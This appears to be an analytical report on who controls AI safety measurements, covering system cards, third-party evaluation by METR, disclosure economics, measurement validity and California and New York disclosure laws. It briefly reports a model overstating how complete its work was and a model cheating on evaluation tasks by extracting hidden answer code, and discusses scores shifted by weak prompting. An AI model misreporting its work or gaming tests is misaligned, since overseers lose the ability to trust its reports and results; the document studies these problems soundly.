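# Who controls safety measurements of AI systems, and how disclosure rules shape their influence

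## What is measured, who measures it and what control means

Safety measurements of AI systems are the numbers and written judgements that companies, governments and researchers use to decide how dangerous a model is and what precautions it needs. They include the amount of computing used to train the model, its test scores, and its developer's reports on its risks. Most come from frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable of their time. The disclosure regime is the mixture of laws and voluntary commitments that sets who must report what, to whom, and with what checks. It determines how far outsiders can test a company's claims.

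On 1 September 2026 the developer Anthropic released one language model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, is for vetted users. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for this release that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold concerns models that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress might threaten international security, including AI.

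Anthropic set that threshold itself in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy is a safety framework, a developer's published plan for testing for severe risks and responding to the results. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if automation has probably caused a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

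To judge whether Mythos 5.1 could replace its researchers, Anthropic relied most on its staff's daily use of the model before release. Staff found that it often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored key instructions. Anthropic also ran CoBench, an in-house test built from faults that its engineers had solved. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and must find the cause of the fault. Anthropic thinks a full substitute for its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. To judge whether AI was speeding up its work, the company looked for a sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and reported none.

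Readers of the card can follow the reasoning but can't check it, because they have no access to the code snapshots or the staff's experience, and Anthropic had redacted many of the acceleration indicators from its public risk report the month before. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had more access. According to METR (2026), Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a member of staff and ten business days of access to the model. In the card's summary, Anthropic described METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment. That is fair but incomplete, because METR added in a footnote that it had collected evidence about research ability and had not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold. The only outside test that Anthropic reported on this question was therefore supporting evidence, and nobody outside the company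 had checked the verdict itself.

### Three kinds of measurement

The verdict on Mythos 5.1 is a safety-framework report, in which a developer compares its results with its own policy and announces where the model falls. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and judged that none reached "High" in AI self-improvement. Developers also publish unwelcome verdicts. OpenAI later announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the level above "High" in its framework.

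Such reports rest largely on the results of evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. On two long virology tasks, for example, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable. Whether a score of 0.87 is meaningful evidence about weapons depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. In one test from the same group, a model must design DNA fragments that get past the screening of gene-synthesis companies. Anthropic doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically, and it plans to drop the test from future cards.

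Compute figures are simpler to state. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), for example 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Lawmakers use it to set compute thresholds, above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, calls such thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It names the number of users as another possible metric and advises lawmakers to keep the power to change both the metric and the threshold value. The training section of the Mythos 5.1 card describes data sources, the company's web crawler and the later fine-tuning but gives no operation count, so outsiders must find one elsewhere or estimate it.

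### The actors

Developers build the models and also do most of the measuring. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, with some outside help. The biosecurity group SecureBio built or co-built several of the biology tests, and the company Dyno Therapeutics worked with Anthropic on two more.

Regulators write or enforce legal duties. Anthropic keeps a separate document for regulatory purposes, the Frontier Compliance Framework, explaining how it meets California and European Union rules. Government testing institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, examine models but are not regulators. A government can also intervene without a formal test. OpenAI previewed the capabilities of its GPT-5.6 models to the US government before their wider launch. At the government's request, it first gave access to a small group of partners whose participation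 it had shared with officials.

Third-party evaluators, such as METR, are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims. Some also place staff inside the company. Auditors have the narrower job of checking and reporting whether a company's conduct meets criteria set in advance. Some proposals would give that job to independent verification organisations, which a government would license or designate to assess AI systems against set criteria.

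Independent estimators use only public information. The research group Epoch AI, for example, combines many benchmark scores into a single capabilities index. Anthropic maintains its own version of that index that includes internal results, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

The public includes customers, investors, academics, journalists and anyone else who reads a system card, and some of them read closely. When Anthropic released the successor model in November, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its card in detail in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and objected to the decision that Mythos 5.2 was also below the automated-research threshold. He accepted the company's decision on biology but asked what higher number would have changed it. He thinks the company collects a lot of data and then decides by impression, though he added that most of the resulting decisions are good.

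The list of actors could be longer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also assigns work to standards bodies and to deployers, the firms that put a model into use.

### Safety facts and the seven steps of control

A safety fact is a statement about an AI system, based on measurement, that others treat as settled when they judge the system's risk. "Mythos 5.1 does not cross the threshold" became a safety fact for every customer who accepted it, and it would have been one even if it were wrong. A verdict remains a claim for readers who dispute it, as Mowshowitz did with the verdict on Mythos 5.2.

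Seven decisions lie behind any safety fact. Whoever makes one of them holds that step of control.

| Step | Who held it in the Mythos 5.1 case |
|---|---|
| What to measure | Anthropic, which wrote both conditions and looked for a doubling as the sign of "dramatic acceleration" |
| Who runs it | Anthropic for most tests; METR for three additional tasks |
| Who pays | Anthropic for its own tests; METR worked under an unpaid agreement |
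| Who gets access | Anthropic, which chose what METR saw and for how long |
| What is published | Anthropic for the card; METR drafted its own summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off the final text |
| When the method changes | Anthropic |
| What follows from the result | Anthropic, under its own policy and the laws that apply to it |

Choosing what to measure is easy to overlook because it happens before there are results to dispute. Ziosi and colleagues place it in the planning stage of risk management, which they say determines which impacts get emphasis, how an organisation measures success or failure, and how much risk it will accept. In Anthropic's case, a different reading of "dramatic", such as 1.5 times or three times as fast, would have produced a different test from the same policy.

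The person running a test makes smaller choices that can matter as much. When METR (2026) began to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, it found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. METR defined cheating as any attempt to exploit bugs in the test environment or use strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR decided what counted as success, but OpenAI still decided what METR had to work with, which included access to the model's raw reasoning, a version named "railfree", and answers to a questionnaire.

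A developer can also control what an evaluator publishes without paying for the evaluation. An unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer for future access. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR (2026) reported the same terms for Mythos 5.2 as for Mythos 5.1. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic had the right to review and edit the text.

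METR had meanwhile negotiated different terms for a larger study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on what was missing. Anthropic used this right on a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

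Changing the method is a less visible form of control. Anthropic tested earlier models on a set of automated research tasks. Recent models beat the best human scores on many of these tasks, so Anthropic stopped giving the results much weight and did not run the tasks on Mythos 5.1. This was sensible, because a test that every new model passes can no longer distinguish between them. But Anthropic also decided when to stop relying on the old evidence and what to replace it with, which was largely the judgement of its own staff.

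Under a safety framework, the developer decides what to do about a result unless a law attaches some consequence to it. A government can also influence that decision by request, as happened with the limited preview of GPT-5.6.

### Four forms of disclosure

Publication is voluntary when a developer releases test results without a legal duty to do so. The developer chooses the format and can stop publishing. Under mandatory publication, a law requires the document, and someone other than the developer has at least some say over its contents. Documents often combine the two. For example, Anthropic promises in its own policy to publish its findings, and the system card that contains them also reports on thresholds from the compliance framework the company keeps for regulators.

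Confidential reporting to a government gives officials information that the public does not get. The law may require it, or a company may volunteer it, as OpenAI did with its preview. Officials can act on details too sensitive to publish, such as a working method of attack. But outside researchers cannot see these reports, so they cannot correct mistakes in them.

In outside verification, someone independent of the developer examines the evidence for a particular claim and reports whether the evidence supports it. This requires more than outside testing. In its ten days with Mythos 5.1, METR produced new evidence alongside Anthropic's claim. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by contrast, METR read a private version of the company's risk report and extensive other non-public data, and judged the company's argument. Verification can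 also cover whole companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that they use internally.

Bommasani and colleagues argue for combining these forms under the motto "trust but verify". They want companies to publish more, and they also call for third-party assessment, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harms after release.

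### What each kind of evidence can show

The debate over who should control these measurements draws on several kinds of evidence, which can establish different things. The wording of a statute establishes who has a duty and who may enforce it. Finding out whether companies comply, and whether anyone reads what they file, requires other evidence.

The range around an estimate usually deserves more attention than the central figure. On Anthropic's capability index, Mythos 5.1 scores 161.98 (95% interval 158.20 to 169.00) and the earlier Claude Opus 5 scores 160.73 (157.35 to 167.11). The intervals overlap heavily, so "about equal" is a far better-supported conclusion than "Mythos 5.1 is ahead". An outsider's estimate of training compute needs the same caution when it falls near a legal threshold.

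Researchers also compare several developers' frameworks and system cards by scoring them against a checklist. The scores measure what developers write about their practices. Anthropic, for example, examined cases in which Mythos 5.1 fell short of a skilled researcher but chose not to quote specific examples. That omission might well count as a gap even though the company did the work, and a well-described procedure that staff seldom follow might get full marks.

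A case report such as METR's gives details that no checklist captures, including how much time the evaluator had and what the developer cut. But it describes a company that agreed to give the evaluator access, and companies that refuse may well be different.

Experiments provide the best evidence of cause. If researchers randomly assign firms to different audit rules and the firms' reports then diverge, the rules are very probably the reason. The relevant experiments come from other industries, though, so applying their results to frontier AI requires a further argument about how similar the industries are. Bommasani and colleagues, facing a similar shortage, also accepted historical cases, simulations and reasoned analysis as evidence. They noted that medical researchers often rank randomised trials first, but considered the science of AI evaluation too immature for that standard.

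## What theories of accounting, disclosure and measurement predict

Scholars in three fields studied self-reported measurements long before AI companies published system cards. Sociologists of accounting asked why officials and investors rely on numbers. Economists asked when a company will reveal what it knows about its own product, and social scientists worked out how to tell whether a score measures what its name suggests. Their examples were dams, company accounts and school tests, so their work can't settle anything about frontier developers, but it does offer fairly definite predictions that evidence about AI can support or contradict.

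### Why outsiders ask for numbers

The historian Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, calls quantification a "technology of distance". Strangers can't rely on each other's judgement as people in a close-knit group can, so they ask for explicit rules and figures that don't depend on who produced them. Porter concludes that impersonal rules are a response to distrust, either inside a profession or in the society around it.

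One of his main examples is cost-benefit analysis, which he traces to the US Army Corps of Engineers, the agency that built dams and waterways. The congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and seldom scrutinized its calculations. A law of 1936 then required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before building it. The law had no abrupt effect. Pressure on the Corps came from electricity companies, which disliked public dams, and railways, which disliked canals. Both sent representatives to congressional hearings, where they made the Corps explain its sampling methods, freight forecasts and assumptions about interest rates. They won few of these disputes, but they made the agency's discretion very hard to defend.

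The Corps also clashed with a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation. Both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California, and a presidential directive made the choice of agency depend on the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control. The agencies calculated benefits by different methods and got contradictory results. After more than a decade of open fighting, uniform methods seemed the only way to prevent another such dispute.

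American accountants had a similar experience. In the 1920s and 1930s, some of their leaders argued that numbers alone often mislead and that the public should rely on professional judgement. They largely lost the argument, and the profession set up its own standards board to stop a government regulator from dictating everything. Porter suggests defining an elite as the people entitled to use discretion in matters of public interest, and accountants barely qualify because they must follow detailed rules.

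Anthropic could base its verdict on Mythos 5.1 mainly on its own staff's experience, and no outsider could make it do otherwise. If Porter is right, frontier developers will keep this freedom until a strong opponent contests their figures, and they will spell out their methods first where such an opponent exists. A law that merely requires a number may change little, as the US Army Corps of Engineers found after 1936.

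### Audits, common scales and measures that change things

The accounting scholar Power (1999), in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, argued that people expect more of audits than auditors can deliver. He also thought that audits impose values of their own on the organisations they examine, often with harmful side effects. An organisation that expects an audit has good reason to produce written procedures and signed forms, which are much easier for an auditor to check than whether the procedures make anyone safer.

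In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply Power's idea to industrial disasters and AI. They list performing risk-management tasks as ends in themselves among the conditions that precede accidents. They also count auditing and documenting individual AI models among "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". They apply this judgement to a whole field but don't measure how often it holds. It would seem too harsh if outside reviews regularly led developers to delay a release or add a safeguard.

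Numbers also let people compare things that have little in common by using a common metric. Mennicken and Espeland (2019) call this commensuration in *What's New with Numbers?*, a review of research on quantification. The term comes from Espeland's earlier work with Mitchell Stevens. A cost-benefit ratio puts irrigation and flood control on one scale, and an AI capabilities index does the same with a model's results on many unrelated tests. Whoever designs the scale decides which differences matter and how much of one thing makes up for a lack of another. Critics can dispute these weights or deny that the things belong on one scale at all.

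Combined figures tend to spread more widely than the notes that explain them. Mennicken and Espeland report that aggregate development statistics for African countries are often arbitrary and full of errors, yet look accurate and influence who gets scarce resources. Readers of an AI index may well repeat its score without its uncertainty interval.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how measures and models can alter the things they describe. With Yuval Millo, he traced how people in financial markets put models into practice, which can make the models more or less true. His later work with Taylor Spears followed a family of models that helped create the markets behind the 2008 financial crisis. A compute threshold may well affect the next training run in a similar way. A developer knows the threshold when planning the run and can stop just short of it, or move effort to work that the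 official count leaves out. Known compute figures should then cluster just below the thresholds, and training compute would become a worse guide to an AI model's abilities, partly because lawmakers had chosen to rely on it.

### The case for numbers as a restraint

Numbers have also often helped people other than those who produced them. In 70 BC, when Cicero accused the official Gaius Verres of corruption, he asked his audience to listen to tedious figures because they showed indecent profits from tax collection. Mennicken and Espeland give this example and many modern ones. Alfred Kinsey's 1948 survey of American men, which found that homosexual experience was far from rare, helped gay people to organise politically. In Britain, the Radical Statistics Group has campaigned since 1975 against the misuse of statistics inside and outside government.

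Porter's own work supports this objection. In Triple Canopy's interview *the greatest number*, he says strict rules enforce "a kind of equality", because nobody gets special treatment. He makes the same point about income tax in his essay. If the authorities merely asked citizens for a fair share, people would plead hardship or point to their other good works. The Corps, too, lost some of its freedom because the law gave its opponents a standard to hold it to.

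The objection is valid but limited, because the railways and electricity companies had advantages that readers of a system card usually lack. They could question the Corps in public about its methods, and they had their own experts. Mennicken and Espeland warn that citizens often can't see how officials produced a figure and have to guess what the officials left out. Similarly, critics can hold Anthropic to the 85% mark on its CoBench test, but they can't rerun the test.

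Power also thought rigorous audits were necessary, writing in The Independent in the 1990s that fraud and waste tend to spread without strict external oversight. He objected that Britain had let a narrow idea of auditing crowd out other kinds of accountability. For AI, both camps can agree that a published measurement will restrain a developer to the extent that somebody with different interests can inspect or repeat it.

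### When silence gives a company away

Economists start from a more hopeful argument, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. Suppose every developer knows how safe its own model is, on a scale from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely. Customers can't see this value, but a developer can prove it to them at no cost. Each developer wants customers to think as highly of its model as possible.

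If no developer published its safety score, customers would assume each had the average, 50. Every developer above 50 would then gain by publishing. Once those developers had published, customers would know that the rest scored between 0 and 50 and would value them at 25, so every developer above 25 would want to publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the very worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing. If it worked this well for AI, governments would hardly need disclosure laws, because customers would infer a low score from silence.

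The argument needs several conditions. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), Grossman and Milgrom's central condition is that a company can prove any true claim. Customers must also know that the company has the information and draw the right conclusion when it keeps quiet (laboratory experiments have tested whether people do). Publishing must usually also be cheap.

**If publishing is costly.** Suppose that publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 15 points. The money might go on verification, or the loss might come from helping competitors. Call the quality of the developer that is just indifferent t. If it publishes, it gets t − 15. If it stays silent, customers put it together with everyone below t, whose average is t/2. The two are equal when

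t − 15 = t/2, which gives t = 30.

Developers whose models are worth less than 30 publish nothing, and customers value all of those models at 15. A developer whose model is worth 20 would get only 5 by publishing, compared with 15 by staying silent, so it has no reason to publish even though customers slightly undervalue its model.

**If some developers have no result.** Now make publishing free again, but suppose that half of developers never ran the test and can't prove it. A developer with a poor result can pretend to be one of them. Out of every 100 developers, 50 are untested, and their average quality is 50. Of the 50 that did test, t/2 have results below t, and those results average t/2. The indifferent developer's quality must equal the average quality of everyone who stays silent:

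t = (50 × 50 + t/2 × t/2) / (50 + t/2), which simplifies to t²/200 + t − 50 = 0.

The positive solution is about 41.4. Roughly 29 of the 100 developers publish and 71 stay silent, including 21 that are hiding a result. Customers value a silent developer that scored 10 at about 41. Untested developers are worse off, because customers would value them at 50 if they could prove they had no result to hide.

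Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, set out a formula that covers both problems. For this example, with q as the share of developers without a result and c as the cost of publishing, it becomes

q(50 − t + c) = (1 − q)(t²/200 − ct/100).

| Share without a result | Cost of publishing | Developers hide results below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 30 |
| 1% | 0 | 9 |
| 10% | 0 | 24 |
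| 50% | 0 | 41 |
| 50% | 15 | 57 |

Even when only one in ten developers has no test result, almost a quarter of those that did test can hide what they found by passing as untested.

A duty to publish does not remove this cover if developers have no duty to test. A regulator can order companies to publish every result they hold, but to enforce the order it must know which companies hold one. Even if it knows, a developer that hasn't yet tested can expect a result of 50 on average, and customers will also value it at 50 if it never tests. If testing costs anything, a company that cares only about its valuation is better off not testing. A duty to test everything would leave no company without a result, and free publication would then lead companies to disclose their results, as Grossman and Milgrom described.

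The developer may still choose the test. The classic models take a company's knowledge as given, but *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) models a sender that starts out uninformed and can privately decide what to learn. This is closer to the position of a developer that can try several tests in-house before deciding which to include in a system card. The developer may also choose whether to disclose a result based on its age. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models companies that hold accurate observations of different ages about something that keeps changing. If certification costs anything, companies with fresh observations certify them and those with sufficiently stale ones stay silent. A missing date on a test result may therefore be a sign that the result is old.

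### Why some companies publish bad news

Bertomeu and colleagues show that unravelling can survive a fixed cost of disclosure if very bad outcomes are common enough. In the example above, a developer near the bottom loses little by staying silent, because the other silent developers are only slightly worse. If some of them could be catastrophically worse, they would lower the group's average so much that disclosing would be worth the 15-point cost. The safety of AI models might be distributed this way. But the argument depends on customers taking the catastrophe into account, and a customer who wants a good coding assistant may not.

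In the standard fixed-cost model, companies publish good news and hide bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues let the cost of disclosure vary between companies and assume outsiders can't observe it. A company with a low cost may then publish a poor result that another company would hide. They tested this on managers' earnings forecasts, which included many unfavourable surprises, and estimated that disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely.

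OpenAI admitted that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, but it and other developers may still be strategically withholding other bad news. One such admission is little evidence of what other developers are holding back, or of what OpenAI does when publication would harm it more.

Redactions are also hard to interpret because outsiders can't observe the costs of disclosure. Anthropic redacted much of METR's most informative evidence in October to keep it from competitors, and helping competitors is the kind of cost the theory describes. But a reader can't distinguish a redaction that protects a trade secret from one that hides an embarrassing finding. METR's right to disclose whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material helps, because METR had seen both versions.

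### From a concept to a score

Even if a developer runs every test and publishes every result, readers still need to know what the scores mean. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the social sciences' approach to this problem into computer science. Many things that people want to measure, such as a teacher's effectiveness, cannot be observed directly. A researcher has to define the concept, pick observable properties that seem related to it, and specify how to combine them into a score. Each step involves assumptions, and the score can end up measuring something other than the intended concept.

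They begin with height, which seems to need no theory at all. But somebody must decide whether shoes and hair count. The measurement also contains an error:

measured height = true height + error.

If measurement errors are random and average out to zero, taking more measurements brings the average closer to the truth. But men and women both tend to exaggerate their heights on dating websites, so averaging a thousand self-reported heights leaves the exaggeration in place. The same would apply to developers' reports about their own models if the errors tended to favour the developer. A longer system card would then contain more numbers with the same bias.

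Of the three kinds of AI measurement, training compute is the most like height. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests treating hardware quantities as physical scientists treat length and mass, and behaviour such as scheming as psychologists treat intelligence or personality. Disputes about compute should then mostly concern what to count, like whether to include shoes when measuring height, and a good convention could settle many of them. Disputes about dangerous capabilities are more fundamental because people may disagree about the concept itself.

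In American healthcare, a choice of indicator caused serious harm. Hospitals used models to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. The designers assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, and used the cost of care to represent need. But Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than equally ill white patients, and a model could predict costs perfectly and still select the wrong people. Jacobs and Wallach recount that only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black.

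Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide measurement into four levels: a broad background concept, a precise "systematized" version of it, an instrument such as a test, and the resulting measurements. They think machine-learning researchers often jump from the broad concept straight to the instrument. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposed a structured form for writing out the systematized version, and a worksheet for checking it.

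Anthropic interpreted "dramatic acceleration" as a sustained doubling, so critics at least have a specific threshold to dispute. Its other condition, the replacement of its researchers, is much broader than the fault-finding that CoBench tests, which is presumably why the company relied more on its staff's experience.

### How to judge a measure

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and treat it as a matter of degree that people have to argue for. Face validity means that the results look plausible. Content validity means that the measure covers the whole concept, which is plainly the hard part for CoBench. Convergent validity means that the measure agrees with other good measures of the same concept. Discriminant validity would be in doubt if a model did well on CoBench mainly because it knew the tools in Anthropic's code.

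The remaining aspects of validity concern how a measure is used. A measure has predictive validity if it helps to predict related facts that it does not include, such as whether researchers hand over more of their work to models with higher scores. Similarly, it has hypothesis validity if its scores support sensible theories about the concept. Consequential validity concerns the effects of acting on the scores.

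Measures that share a flaw can agree and still be wrong. COMPAS, a system that American courts use to predict reoffending, counts a new arrest as a new crime. Its scores would probably agree with those of other systems that also count arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count false arrests as crimes. Two AI capability indices could likewise agree only because they share many benchmarks. An outside evaluator therefore adds much more if it uses a different method.

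Evidence from one system can also mislead when applied to another. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX-8 had already performed well on a military tanker, the KC-46. Kroll and colleagues note that the subsystem worked differently on the MAX-8 in important ways, which Boeing did not communicate to pilots, and that a series of fatal accidents followed. A developer that relies on an older model's test results to clear a newer one makes the same kind of inference, and should explain why the differences between the models don't matter.

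Some disagreements about measurement are about values. Jacobs and Wallach show this for fairness, where researchers argued over formulas but disagreed about what people owe each other. Setting an AI threshold also involves a value choice, because it implies a view about how much danger is acceptable and who should bear it. The developer that writes the definition makes this choice first, and readers who see only a score may not notice the choice.

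### When a score becomes a target

Even a valid measure can stop working once people have a reason to influence it. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart argued that a stable statistical relationship in the economy tends to break down when the authorities try to use it for control. This is known as Goodhart's law. The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social programmes later in the decade. According to Campbell's law, the more people rely on an indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor.

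Both effects appeared in school testing. Many American school districts measured teachers by changes in their students' test scores, and some used the results to decide who kept their jobs. Jacobs and Wallach describe how schools manipulated their scores and teachers taught to the test. The scores became a poorer sign of good teaching, as Goodhart would expect, and the teaching became narrower, which was Campbell's concern. The measure wasn't very reliable to begin with. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

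AI developers may train models, on purpose or by accident, to do well on the tests that matter for regulation or publicity. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review of AI evaluation, found that benchmarks often fail at their intended task, even when no one acts in bad faith. Rising scores alone can't show whether developers are training models to do well on particular tests, because models really are improving. A better check is to compare scores on a well-known test with scores on a new test of the same ability. If scores on the well-known test rise faster after a law or company policy attaches consequences to it, Goodhart's law is the likely explanation.

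A developer can also have a reason to want a low score, for example when a high score on a biology test would require expensive safeguards. Weak prompting or too little time on the test will make the model look safer. Readers used to worrying about inflated scores could easily miss this.

### Rules on display

Work by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gives another reason to doubt safety documents. Organisations adopt formal rules partly because outsiders expect them to, but following those rules closely may get in the way of daily work. An organisation can deal with this conflict by displaying the rules while its staff work differently. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. It doesn't require any intent to deceive, and the people who write the rules may sincerely believe in them.

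*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of changes to developers' safety frameworks, contrasts decoupling with a more innocent explanation, "structural secrecy". Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, used this term to describe how no department in a specialised organisation sees all of the deviations that have built up. If the same is true of safety frameworks, the people who write a list of changes will miss some of them, and the omissions should be uneven but not favour the company. Under decoupling, by contrast, changes that look bad should be harder to find than changes that look good.

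A lopsided pattern would be evidence that structural secrecy is not the whole explanation. It would not establish decoupling, because the economics of disclosure also predicts that companies will keep quiet about bad news. To show decoupling, a researcher has to compare the written rule with what staff do, which usually requires access to the company.

### Predictions to test

These are the main predictions, with evidence that would count against each:

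- **Challenge makes methods stricter.** Developers will specify their measurements most fully where a regulator, rival or evaluator can contest them. Equally detailed methods in areas that nobody contests would count against this.
- **Reviewers will check paperwork more than safety.** Outside reviews that often change a release decision or a safeguard would suggest that Power's worry doesn't apply here.
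- **Compute thresholds will change training runs.** Reliable figures that show no clustering below the thresholds, and no shift towards uncounted work, would be evidence against it.
- **Optional tests will leave convenient gaps.** Developers will report less where they can plausibly have no result. If they report just as fully without a duty to test, the model has missed something important.
- **High stakes will weaken scores.** Results on a test that carries consequences will drift away from results on fresh tests of the same ability, upwards or downwards depending on what the developer gains.
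- **Public rules will differ from practice.** Unfavourable changes will be less visible than favourable ones, and inside access will reveal departures from the written policy. Close agreement between documents and conduct, including at companies that did not volunteer for inspection, would be strong evidence against decoupling.

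## What the disclosure laws require and whom they empower

If a law requires a company to publish test results but not to run tests, the company can avoid disclosure by not testing. Among the main laws on frontier AI, only the European Union's AI Act directly requires developers to evaluate their most capable models. California, New York and Illinois instead require large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. There is still little evidence about the effects of the state laws, because the oldest took effect only in January 2026.

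### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as copied in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

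A smaller frontier developer must publish a few basic facts about each new model (such as its release date and intended uses), report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only a large developer must write a framework and summarise its risk assessments. The penalty clause also covers only large developers, so a smaller company that ignores its duties faces no fine under the Act.

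Legislators limit what developers must look for by defining catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes many small harms that add up to a large one, as well as harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

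Within those limits, the developer decides nearly everything. Its framework must describe how it "approaches" ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its own models internally. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), describes the bill as very light-touch and notes that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company that never uses outside assessors could probably meet the requirement on that topic by saying so.

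The developer also controls changes of method. It must review the framework once a year, and if it makes a material change it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It doesn't need anyone's permission. (How well companies explain their revisions is a separate question, which comparisons of the documents can answer.)

With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. It can publish these in a system card. The law requires only summaries, so readers have no right to the underlying data.

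California's Office of Emergency Services receives more information, which is confidential. Developers send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. None of these reports is open to public records requests. The public will get an anonymised summary of incidents once a year, starting in January 2027.

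A developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It doesn't need an official's approval first, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category and a far smaller share for the leading developers. A company can face a penalty for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false or misleading statement, or not following its own framework. A statement that was reasonable and made in good faith is exempt even if it was wrong.

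Earlier drafts gave outsiders more power. The Assembly committee listed what legislators had removed or weakened by September 2025:

- independent audits from 2030
- a maximum penalty of $10 million
- the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers
- publication of risk assessments for models in internal use
- whistleblower protection for contractors
- a broader definition of some critical safety incidents, which had not required actual harm

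*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it.

The whistleblower clause now protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell later called this an "illusion" of protection. That may be too strong, because the Act leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for everyone else. But an engineer outside the safety team who notices a danger and can't point to a broken law has much less protection.

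### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's definitions, framework topics and redaction rules almost word for word.

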